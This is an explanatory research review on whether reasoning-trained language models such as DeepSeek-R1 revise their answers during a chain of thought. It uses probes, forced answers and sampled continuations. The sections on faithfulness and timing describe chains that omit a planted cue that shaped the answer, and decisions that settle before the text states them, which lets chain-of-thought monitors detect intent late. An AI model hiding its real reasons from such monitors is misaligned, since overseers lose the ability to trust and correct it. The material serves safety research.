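# Whether reasoning-trained language models update their beliefs during a chain of thought

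## What it means for a model to update a belief while reasoning

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works on a question, before it gives its final answer. Since 2024, developers have trained some models to write long ones. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In R1's chains, the model tries a method, breaks off with "wait", and starts again, much like a person working on paper. A person who works that way usually begins with a hunch and revises it. The model may likewise revise an estimate of the answer as it writes, or it may settle on an answer early and keep writing anyway. Experiments on small models in 2025 raised the question of which happens, and researchers have since studied it in much larger models.

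In a multiple-choice question, a shop raises the price of a coat by 20 percent and later cuts the new price by 20 percent. Is the final price (A) the same as the original, (B) 4 percent lower, (C) 4 percent higher or (D) 20 percent lower? A model writes that the two changes seem to cancel, but that it should check with a coat costing 100. The price rises to 120, and cutting that by 20 percent, or 24, leaves 96. The model correctly answers B.

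We could stop the model after every sentence and measure the probability it gives each option. In one version, A is at 60 percent and B at 25 percent after the remark about cancelling. B rises to 70 percent when the text reaches 24, because a cut of 24 outweighs a rise of 20, and passes 99 percent when the text reaches 96. In the other version, B stays at 97 percent from the first line to the end. Both chains contain the same words, so nobody could tell the versions apart by reading them.

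Both patterns occur in real chains of thought. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90 percent from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first favoured the answer that fits the older Python 2, reaching 90 percent, then switched to a different answer at about the point where the text discussed the difference between the two versions. Boppana and colleagues call the "New World Order" chain performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the model's measured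 answer is already fixed.

### How a model writes a chain

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), the probability that it comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of the input "Who directed Fight Club?". The system might pick "David" at random according to these probabilities, append it to the input and run the model again, which might yield "Fincher". The model generates a chain of thought in the same way, but runs many more times before the answer. Its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout. If anything like a belief changes during a chain, the change must therefore be in the text so far or in what the model computes from that text.

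The model does that computation in a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each token is first converted into a long list of numbers. Every layer combines this list with those of the earlier tokens and passes a revised list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. From the top layer's output, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

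In this design, information moves up the stack of layers and forward along the text. It returns to the lower layers only when the top of the stack produces a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud on tasks that the model could do without writing anything. The coat question is probably one of these easier tasks. A large model may well do the two small multiplications inside its layers before the first word of the chain appears, in which case we should expect the second version of the story.

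### Prompted, reasoning-trained and distilled models

Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that large models write out intermediate steps when a few worked examples with such steps precede a new question. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy of the time on a standard set of math word problems. A *prompted model* is a model of this kind, which has had no reasoning training and writes a chain of thought only because of its prompt.

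A *reasoning-trained model* has been trained to write long chains of thought, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 in September 2024 and described its training only in outline. OpenAI reported that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain productively, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 12 percent. OpenAI never showed users o1's raw chains and has since marked the model as deprecated.

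DeepSeek published far more. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a model they called R1-Zero, which went straight from ordinary pre-training on text to reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then graded each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

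advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how much the model may change at once. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent and its chains grew much longer. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. One intermediate version stopped in the middle of an equation and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

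Training grades the attempt as a whole. In a successful attempt, a paragraph that corrected a wrong answer gets the same credit as one that restated an answer already settled. Training therefore rewards right answers but doesn't directly reward text that reflects the model's current answer. Boppana and colleagues argue similarly that, for reasoning models in general, relevance and sound evidence tend to increase reward, while brevity and clarity do not. This would explain why chains stay on topic but continue long after the answer has settled.

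R1's training was more varied than that of R1-Zero, whose chains were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, fine-tuned again on broader data, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, but the harmlessness reward also covered the chain. R1's chains were therefore shaped mainly, but not only, by the reward for correct answers.

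A *distilled model* learns by imitating another model's outputs. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. These models write chains that look like R1's, with the same checks and second thoughts. In principle, a model could learn to write text that looks like revision without revising any belief, which is one reason to interpret results from distilled models separately from R1's. Prompted models differ from R1 more visibly. On one set of competition problems, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average, about a tenth of R1's output, and Guo and colleagues note that models without reasoning training rarely backtrack or try another approach.

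### What "belief" stands for

From here on, a belief means a probability distribution over the possible final answers, measured at some point in the chain. In the coat example, it is four numbers that add up to one. An update is a change in those numbers between one point and a later one. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) illustrates an update on a question without fixed options, in which 12 is the most probable answer at first and probability then moves from it to 18. The whole distribution is more useful than the best guess alone because it also captures updates that leave the best guess unchanged, such as a rise from 55 to 95 percent on the same option.

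We can measure a model's belief at a given point in its chain of thought by the answer it would give if stopped there, or by the answer it will give if it continues. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows that these two answers can differ at the same point in the same chain.

The definition makes no claim about consciousness and leaves out most of what philosophers mean by "belief". Keeling and Street discuss credences, which are degrees of confidence understood as real mental states that help to explain what an agent does. They find it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and doubt that the usual measurements would detect them. For instance, if a researcher asks a model the same question a hundred times and counts the answers, the count depends on the "temperature", a setting chosen by the user that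 sharpens or flattens the probabilities. This is a serious objection to inferring a mental state from the count. It is a weaker objection to a definition that claims only a distribution over answers, but it means that a reported belief describes a model under particular settings.

The distribution defined above also leaves out truth, since it only forecasts the model's own answer. If a user hints that the coat costs the same as before and the model is about to go along with the hint, its measured belief in A is high, even if its activations also contain the correct result. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information without being a belief, because beliefs are held to a special standard, truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets stricter criteria for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity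 across subjects and use by the model. It finds that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

There is still a case for using the word "belief". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that, for highly capable models, a single number inferred from a model's outputs and read as its degree of belief lets an observer predict its responses to new prompts. But not every answer that can be extracted from a model should be taken as its belief, because the answer may not be stable. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of written-out arithmetic, models could sometimes give the right result straight from the prompt, but that result was generally not stable as the chain went on, and stable correct answers came near the end.

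### Change, cause and report

People who ask whether a chain of thought is "real" may be asking whether the measured answer changes as the chain proceeds, whether the text causes that change, or whether the text accurately describes what caused it. It is easy to mistake a result on one of these questions for a result on another.

Measuring the answer at several points in the chain shows whether it changes. Showing that the text caused the change also requires intervening on the text, because the numbers for the coat could move even if what the sentences said had no effect. The model might simply use the extra passes to compute, in which case other words would have served as well. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain and seeing whether the final answer changes too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes an early-exit test, which cuts the chain at each step and measures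 how much that step shifted the probability of the final answer. Across three models and four reasoning tasks, steps had an effect up to a certain boundary. After it, the probability stayed essentially unchanged, although the text still contained hedging and re-checking.

That flat stretch in the answer's probability is good evidence that the later text did not change the answer, but weaker evidence that it could not have. A check that comes out as expected leaves the probability where it was, even though the same check might have changed the answer if the arithmetic had come out differently. Telling these cases apart would require planting a different result in the chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

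Whether a chain of thought truthfully reports the reasons for an answer is a further, separate question, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) show most clearly in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or a metadata field that named one. When the model switched to the cued option, they had another model, GPT-4.1, judge whether the chain acknowledged the cue as a reason. They also tracked the model's confidence in its final answer at each step. They expected confidence to be high and flat in chains that did not acknowledge the cue, because the cue would have determined the answer before the model wrote any text.

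Changes in a model's confidence often did not match whether its chain of thought disclosed the use of a planted cue. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model, confidence in the cued answer rose during chains that never mentioned using the cue, so the text helped produce the answer but omitted a reason for it. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning-trained model, some chains openly mentioned the cue while confidence stayed high and roughly level, so the text was truthful about the cue but did not change the model's confidence. Although the test covers only two cues, and a chain that discloses one may still omit something else, the results show that the shape of a confidence curve cannot establish whether a chain is honest.

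### Why the timing matters

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend chain-of-thought monitoring as one safety measure among several. A monitor is an automated system that reads a model's chain and flags signs of intended misbehaviour, so that someone can block or review the action. OpenAI cited the possibility of such monitoring as one reason for not training o1's raw chains on policy compliance or user preferences, provided the chain is "faithful and legible". Monitoring the text also depends on the model's decision appearing there as it is made. Boppana and colleagues warn that when the answer forms early, a monitor that relies on the text may detect it only later.

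A model can settle on an action long before its reasoning states the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models choosing actions and found that a median of 50.6 percent of the reasoning text came after the preferred action had stopped changing. The chains named a direction as their answer 29 times before that point and 1,751 times after it, so a monitor that waits for the model to name its choice would nearly always detect the choice after it had settled. Of the sentences before that point, 68 percent described the model's surroundings, as one would expect if the model were still deciding.

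Newer models can do more without writing anything down, which may widen the gap between their reasoning and their written chains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says that this progress in recent frontier models already casts doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. The paper also found that models became easier to monitor when they were explicitly trained to write chains that help predict their behaviour, but it did not establish how well these gains survive further training.

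## What the tests found in models without reasoning training

Early attempts to measure a changing answer used prompted models, whose chains are short and easy to divide into sentences. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model that had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to be a helpful assistant, but not to reason at length. They collected 100 chains for each multiple-choice question, cut every chain after each sentence, and asked the model for its most likely answer given the text so far. An answer given when the chain is cut short is called a *forced answer*.

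If the forced answer after one sentence already matches the answer after the whole chain, the remaining sentences did not change it. Lanham and colleagues call such text post-hoc reasoning, and the amount they found varied widely between question sets. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time, and forced answers often did not match the final one until the last two sentences. The chains averaged four sentences, so on AQuA the model typically reached its final answer in the second half.

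A chain can evidently change a model's answer without improving it, so the model's need for the chain explains only part of the pattern. The model got 96 percent of the easiest science questions right with or without a chain, while the chain raised its accuracy on AQuA's algebra questions from 28 to 43 percent. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, the chain raised accuracy by only one point but affected the model's answers more than on any other task except AQuA.

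Lanham and colleagues also planted a mistake in one sentence of the chain, let the model continue from there, and recorded whether the final answer changed. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as before by how much the answer depended on the text. Measured dependence was somewhat higher for planted mistakes than for cuts on all eight tasks, which suggests that a chain can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't need the chain. Part of the difference may be noise, though, because regenerating the rest of a chain can change the answer by chance.

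In another test, they replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. This did not raise accuracy on any task, so the benefit of a chain came from its words rather than from the extra computation that additional tokens allow. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a chain more often than the model with 175 billion, presumably because the larger model could more often answer straight away.

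### Three measurements on the same arithmetic questions

Experiments published in 2025 combined forced answers with measurements, on the same chains, of where each chain was heading and whether the model's activations already contained the answer. The researcher used five of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (written 0.5B to 14B). The questions were simple arithmetic from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, reduced to three options each. One question was to add 10 to 50, multiply by 100 and divide by 50, with the options (A) 110, (B) 120 and (C) 210.

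The models could hardly do these questions without writing anything. Guessing would give 33.3 percent.

| Accuracy | 0.5B | 1.8B | 4B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain | 33.6% | 34.9% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| With a chain | 45.8% | 79.3% | 88.2% | 83.3% | 81.2% |

With a chain of thought, the two largest models did slightly worse than the 4B model because they often wrote "none of the above" when the chain ended in a number that was not among the options. This counted as wrong, whereas the smaller models picked an option at random in such cases and were sometimes right.

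For the first measurement, the researcher generated a reference chain for each question at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. The model then wrote ten continuations from the end of each sentence in that chain, at temperature 0.7. The *outcome forecast* at each point is the share of continuations that end in each answer option.

In every model except the 0.5B one, nearly all continuations of a correct reference chain were also correct, wherever in the chain they started. When the reference chain was wrong, continuations from its early sentences still reached the correct answer fairly often in the larger models, but continuations from later sentences mostly did not. We would expect this if the chain contains a mistake somewhere in the middle, because only continuations that start before the mistake can avoid it. Even so, many continuations from the start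 of these chains repeated the same wrong answer, so some of the errors were not just chance mistakes in a single chain.

For the second measurement, the researcher cut the reference chain after each sentence and added "The answer is" to force an answer, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. Forced answers were barely better 60 to 80 percent of the way through the chain than at the start. They became reliable only at the end, when the text usually contained the result and the model just had to find the matching letter. On questions that the reference chain got wrong, the final forced answers mostly agreed with the wrong choice, but with less confidence, and the other two options kept a significant share of the probability.

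The third measurement used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations at a single token and turn it into a prediction. The researcher trained them on activations from the middle layer, which had worked best in preliminary trials, to predict the option the chain would eventually choose. For most of the chain, the probes gave each option a probability of about one third, the same as guessing. Near the end, the probability of the right option rose above 90 percent. It peaked when the model wrote the numerical result, such as 120, fell back, and peaked again at the words "The answer is". The probes therefore detected the answer only as the model wrote it down. Training them only on the ends of chains, or replacing them with a small neural network, made little difference.

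The outcome forecasts are compatible with the other two measurements, even though the final answer was nearly certain from the first sentence and neither the forced answer nor the probes revealed it. Similarly, someone who carefully adds up a long column of figures will almost certainly get the correct total but cannot name it halfway down. Anyone who can run the procedure several times can still predict the result.

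### Comparing the measurements with two distances

To compare the three measurements, the researcher treated the models as if they began with an even spread over the options and ended with all the probability on the chosen one. How far is each measured distribution from that starting point, and how far is it from the end? The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives a number for each:

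distance from an even spread = log 3 − H(X)

distance from the final choice = −log X(chosen)

X is the measured distribution, and X(chosen) is the probability it gives to the option chosen at the end of the chain. H(X) is the entropy of X, which is largest when the options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The divergence of P from Q measures the information gained in moving from Q to P, so the first formula measures a move to X and the second a move from X.

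Using both distances distinguishes an uninformative measurement from one that is confident and wrong. An even spread across the three options scores 0 on the first distance and about 1.10 on the second, using natural logarithms. A distribution with 90 percent on the option that the chain will choose and 5 percent on each of the other two scores 0.70 on the first and 0.11 on the second. If the 90 percent is on a different option, the first distance is still 0.70, but the second rises to 3.00.

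The researcher averaged each measurement's distance from an even spread and from the model's final choice over all questions and all steps in the chain. The 0.5B model was erratic throughout. In the other models, outcome forecasts were far from an even spread and close to the final choice, while the probes stayed close to an even spread. Forced answers fell between the two in their distance from an even spread, but were nearly as far from the final choice as the probes. A model that had to answer early often leaned towards an option, but often not the one it later chose. All three measurements were further from an even spread in larger models.

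An average over the whole chain doesn't show when a model's confidence changed. A model that gradually became more confident could get the same score as one that had no confidence in an answer for three sentences and full confidence in the fourth. The distances are good for comparing instruments, but the curves over time are better evidence about updating.

### A false signal from the answer letters

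One version of the probe experiment seemed to show beliefs changing partway through the chain of thought. The researcher had noticed that training probes to predict the final answer could mislabel early activations. If a model leans towards A early on but finally chooses B, its early activations are labelled "B". The researcher therefore trained the probes to predict the forced answer at the same point in the chain instead.

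These probes had lower error, sometimes much lower. When the researcher plotted the probes' predictions, the chains split into two groups early and then came together rather suddenly, which looked very much like models starting with different beliefs and converging.

The signal turned out to be largely spurious. The Qwen models preferred certain answer letters regardless of the question. Without a chain, the 0.5B model chose C on 74 percent of questions and B on all the others. Shuffling the options did not remove this preference, because it was for the letter rather than the option's content. The preferred letter also changed with the position in the chain. If a model tends to answer C when stopped after its first sentence and B when stopped after its second, a probe can do well by detecting which sentence it is in, which is easy, without finding any information about the answer. The two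 groups in the plot corresponded to the first sentence of the chain. After the researcher rebalanced the training data to remove the letter preferences, the pattern mostly disappeared and the results again resembled those of the original probes.

Any probe trained on forced answers could have this problem. It is especially dangerous here because both the artefact and what the researcher hoped to measure vary over the course of the chain. To remove the artefact, the letters have to be balanced at each position, not just over the whole dataset.

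### A larger model and harder questions

The Qwen models may have been too small. A later experiment ran a similar test on Gemma-3 27B, a Google model, with 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Each question offered the correct answer and one wrong one, and the correct answer came first exactly half the time. The experimenter trained linear probes on activations from many layers at each of the last 100 tokens of the chain of thought. The experimenter put all the tokens from a question in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not score well by recognising a chain from its training data.

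The chains averaged about 260 tokens. The probes' accuracy stayed close to chance, 50 percent, until the last 40 tokens, then climbed slowly and reached the model's own accuracy of about 86 percent only in the last ten. That was the ceiling because the probes had to predict the correct answer, which the model sometimes got wrong. The signal, though faint, was strongest in the middle layers, which suggests that the probes had found something the model computed and were not just reading the next word from the top layer.

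A second prompt told Gemma to decide which answer was right, state its confidence, and then convert this into a probability. With this prompt the probes could detect the answer earlier, probably because the model had already written its answer. So the probes could find an answer once the text contained one. This does not show whether they could find an answer the model had not yet written, and 500 questions are few for that purpose when each token's activations contain about 5,000 numbers.

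Asking a model how confident it is avoids the need for probes. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) stopped a model partway through its reasoning on a logical problem and asked for its confidence in the final answer. They hoped to separate the steps that causally influence the answer from reasoning that only sounds plausible. The method needs no training data and works with any model that can output a number. However, that number is also generated text, so a model that recognised the question as a test could output a believable confidence level regardless of what its activations contained.

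### Prompted models that settle early

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, asked whether a model works out the answer first and then explains it, or works it out by writing. They constructed multi-step arithmetic problems, which let them look for the intermediate results as well as the final one. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), reports that the models had not derived the answer by the time they finished reading the question. They computed the intermediate results, and then the answer, while writing the chain. This agrees with the Qwen experiments, but the Qwen probes looked only for the final answer and found nothing for most of the chain, whereas Kudo and colleagues found that the models were computing intermediate results during that time.

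Prompted models do not always work like this. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a story contains an anachronism. They averaged the activations at the last token before the chain of thought, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

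Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probes scored at least 0.98 in every model for anachronisms and judgements of social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport. The range was lower for logical deduction, from 0.69 to 0.88. A chain of thought also helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, from 65 to 90 percent.

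Before training their probes, Cox and colleagues also converted each letter to the answer it stood for, so the probes predicted "yes" or "no" rather than A or B. Because the options were in random order, a preference for one letter could not have produced these scores.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the early answer affected what followed. When they replaced the chain with dots, the answer changed in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They also steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations during writing. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. Because the steering continued throughout the chain, it shows that the direction influences the answer during writing, but not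 that what was present before the first word decided the outcome.

Models could also change an early answer. When Cox and colleagues substituted a chain that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, where a chain helped least. An earlier post on the project, *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, describes a strong mathematics student who sees the answer at once but still writes out the derivation. Such a student may well reconsider if the derivation gives a different answer.

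### Why the first experiments found so little

Some prompted models do have a belief about the answer before they write it, even though the Qwen and Gemma-3 results could be read as showing otherwise. Cox and colleagues found early answers in models of similar size, using about the simplest probe there is. Two of their three Qwen models were smaller than the larger models in the arithmetic experiments. Their probes may have detected a judgement about the sentence ("this is implausible") rather than an expectation about the model's own answer, but the two differ little for a yes-or-no question about plausibility, and either would count as a belief here.

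Weak probes explain part of the null result. The best evidence comes from a side experiment with the Qwen models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions on which a chain of thought barely helps. Forced answers agreed with the final answer more consistently from early on than they did on arithmetic, so the models could infer the answer from the question and a little text. Yet the probes did worse than on arithmetic, and largely failed even at the end of the chain. If probes can fail to detect an answer that the model can give when asked, their failure elsewhere is weak evidence that the answer was absent.

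The position of the probe may be part of the problem. In the middle of a sentence, a model's activations have to help predict the next word, and a belief about the answer need not be present at every token as long as later tokens can retrieve it from earlier ones. Cox and colleagues read the activations just before the model began to respond, which may be a much better position. Researchers have since tried attention probes, which combine activations from many tokens.

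Forced answers are also an imperfect test. Stopping a chain puts the model in a situation it was not in when it wrote the text, and in the Qwen experiments the model also had to do two things at once. If the chain had reached 6,000, the model had to divide by 50 and match the result to a letter before producing any tokens. It might fail to do both even if it had a fair idea of the result. Still, forced answers and probes go wrong for different reasons, and they agreed on arithmetic.

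The simplest explanation for that agreement is that the questions were too hard for the models to answer reliably without a chain of thought. Models that score between 34 and 49 percent without one, where guessing gives 33, have little or no early answer for any test to find. The results of Kudo and colleagues support this explanation, as do the AQuA results of Lanham and colleagues and the lower probe scores on logical deduction. I think it is the most likely explanation for the arithmetic questions. The Gemma-3 result is harder to explain. Many MMLU-Pro questions test knowledge, and a model of that size can probably choose between two options at better than chance without reasoning. If so, some information about the answer was available from the start and the probes missed it. Measuring Gemma's accuracy on the same 500 questions without a chain of thought would help to settle this.

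The Qwen models did update in the sense used here, since the measured probability of the chosen option rose from about a third to above 90 percent. But it rose in one jump, when the result appeared in the text, and a calculator that prints its working would show the same curve. A person giving up a hunch for a better answer would look different. To see that kind of change in a model, we need questions on which the model starts with an opinion that its reasoning can still overturn. The logical deduction task used by Cox and colleagues comes closest. Their probes detected a modest early lean toward an answer in every model, and the chain of thought then raised accuracy in four of the five. Cox and colleagues probed only before the chain began, so their results cannot show at which step a model abandoned its first answer.

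## Choosing models and questions, and predicting the differences

To find the step where a model abandons its first answer, a researcher must be able to read the whole chain of thought and restart the model from any point in it. Probing also requires access to the model's activations. Nobody outside OpenAI can do any of this with o1. OpenAI chose to show users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain, citing user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons.

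### What closed and open models expose

Today's closed models are no easier to study. According to OpenAI's documentation for its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, developers can get a summary of the reasoning but not the text. They can send the encrypted reasoning back to continue a conversation, but from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's system drops that reasoning if they have edited anything before it, partly to stop others from distilling the model. Anthropic has a similar rule for some accounts. According to its developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain, and a different model writes the summary. Anthropic's *Migration guide* adds that Claude Fable 5 rejects requests that supply the start of the reply, a common way to restart a model from a cut chain. Google describes the summaries from its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models as "synthesized versions of the model's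 raw thoughts", but it also tells developers they can view the full thinking process in its AI Studio.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the later Claude 4 models return a summary.

A summary is a poor substitute for the chain because the model never continued from the summary's sentences, so stopping after one of them does not correspond to any moment in the original reasoning. A summariser is also likely to leave out repeated checks and abandoned attempts, which matter most here. Outsiders often cannot measure what a closed model would answer without reasoning, because GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and all Gemini 3 models do not allow reasoning to be turned off. They can still ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this gives an outcome forecast only for the start of the chain.

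Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove these obstacles. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 as the first highly capable reasoning model to give access to its chains. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss, its open-weight model, also returns its raw chain, unlike OpenAI's hosted models. Alibaba's Qwen3 is a third option, but Marjanović and colleagues found that it reasons much like R1, while gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. A result that holds for both R1 and gpt-oss is therefore more likely to be general than one that holds for R1 and Qwen3.

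Boppana and colleagues note that sampling many continuations can take too much compute when the model is as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters, or when the chains are very long. They studied R1 and gpt-oss-120B with probes and forced answers instead. A model with about 32 billion parameters is a better choice for a study that also needs outcome forecasts.

### Four versions of one model

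If R1 revised its answers more than the small Qwen models did in the arithmetic experiments, reasoning training might be the cause, but R1 is also at least 48 times larger and learned from different text. A fairer comparison uses versions of one backbone, meaning the same pre-trained network with different training added afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has all the versions needed, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three of them.

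| Version | Example | Training added to the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Qwen2.5-32B | None |
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example responses and human feedback |
| Distilled | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1's outputs |
| Reasoning-trained | QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |

The base model shows how much revision was present before any of this training, and there may have been some. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which checking and backtracking by the base model played a key role in what reinforcement learning could develop. The instruction-tuned model is the prompted model in this comparison. If the distilled model revises its answers as much as the reasoning-trained one, then imitating long chains is enough to produce revision, without reinforcement learning on the distilled model itself.

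These versions still differ in more than one way. Alibaba has not fully published how it trained QwQ-32B, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that the distilled models, unlike the others, had no further training on human feedback. Comparing DeepSeek's R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a cleaner test of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. R1 is less suitable because it learned partly by imitation. Before R1's last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it mainly on examples from an earlier version of R1. Marjanović and colleagues also warn that R1's human-like habits may owe much to curated data, some of which human annotators had corrected.

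### Questions that leave room for revision

Questions should differ in how much reasoning they require. OpenAI's results for o1 and GPT-4o give a rough guide. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, o1 scored about three or four points higher than GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 51. The gap was widest on problems from AIME, a math competition. A study that includes all three kinds can compare questions a model may answer from memory with questions it probably has to work out.

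Boppana and colleagues used the first two kinds of question. To test recall, they chose MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU in which reviewers marked faulty questions, and kept 5,280 of its 5,700 questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. If a model revises its answer on half of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so small differences between models will be hard to detect.

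Faulty questions can make a model seem to revise its beliefs when it hasn't. *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* mentions a CommonsenseQA question that lists both "refrigerator" and "fridge" as answer options. A model could shift probability between the two without changing any belief.

A fixed list of options makes a belief easy to measure. With four options, a probe has only four outcomes to predict, and a forced answer gives four probabilities to compare. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which is too many for a probe to learn from a few hundred problems. A researcher could make these problems multiple choice, with the model's own frequent mistakes as the wrong options. But a model that sees the options can work backwards from them, so some problems should stay in their original form. Outcome forecasts also work on those problems, because they only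 require counting the final answers.

The options should appear in several orders, with a record of which answer each letter stood for. Otherwise a preference for one letter could look like a belief, as it did in the arithmetic experiments. Very hard questions make this problem worse. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA Diamond out of their comparison of the smaller distilled models because those models defaulted to particular options.

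The best questions for this purpose are ones the model sometimes gets wrong. On questions it always gets right, its confidence may start near 100 percent and have little room to rise, while questions it always gets wrong provide no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. One could sample 20 chains per question, keep the questions with 4 to 16 correct answers, and add some easy ones for comparison. The measurements should then use new chains, because some questions will have fallen in that range by luck.

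### Dividing a long chain into steps

Lanham and colleagues could cut their short chains after each sentence, but R1's chains run to thousands of tokens and keep returning to earlier points. In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 had to add 2 bolts of blue fibre to half as many bolts of white. It reached the correct answer, 3, on its first pass, then re-examined the words "half that much" three times and got 3 each time.

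Harder problems can produce several competing answers. Marjanović and colleagues also asked R1 how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, came back to 240 many cycles later, and finally tried an example that gave 480. Marjanović and colleagues call the first full attempt the bloom cycle and the later ones reconstruction cycles. They use "rumination" for repeated returns to points the model has already considered, and found that such repetition increased with the difficulty of mathematics problems.

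In chains like these, a blank line is a convenient place to cut, but it often doesn't mark the end of a thought. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's line breaks did not consistently match units of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues still divided the chains at blank lines, which makes the procedure easy to repeat. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked models to put a blank line after each step. This instruction may make the steps more regular, but it could also change how the model reasons.

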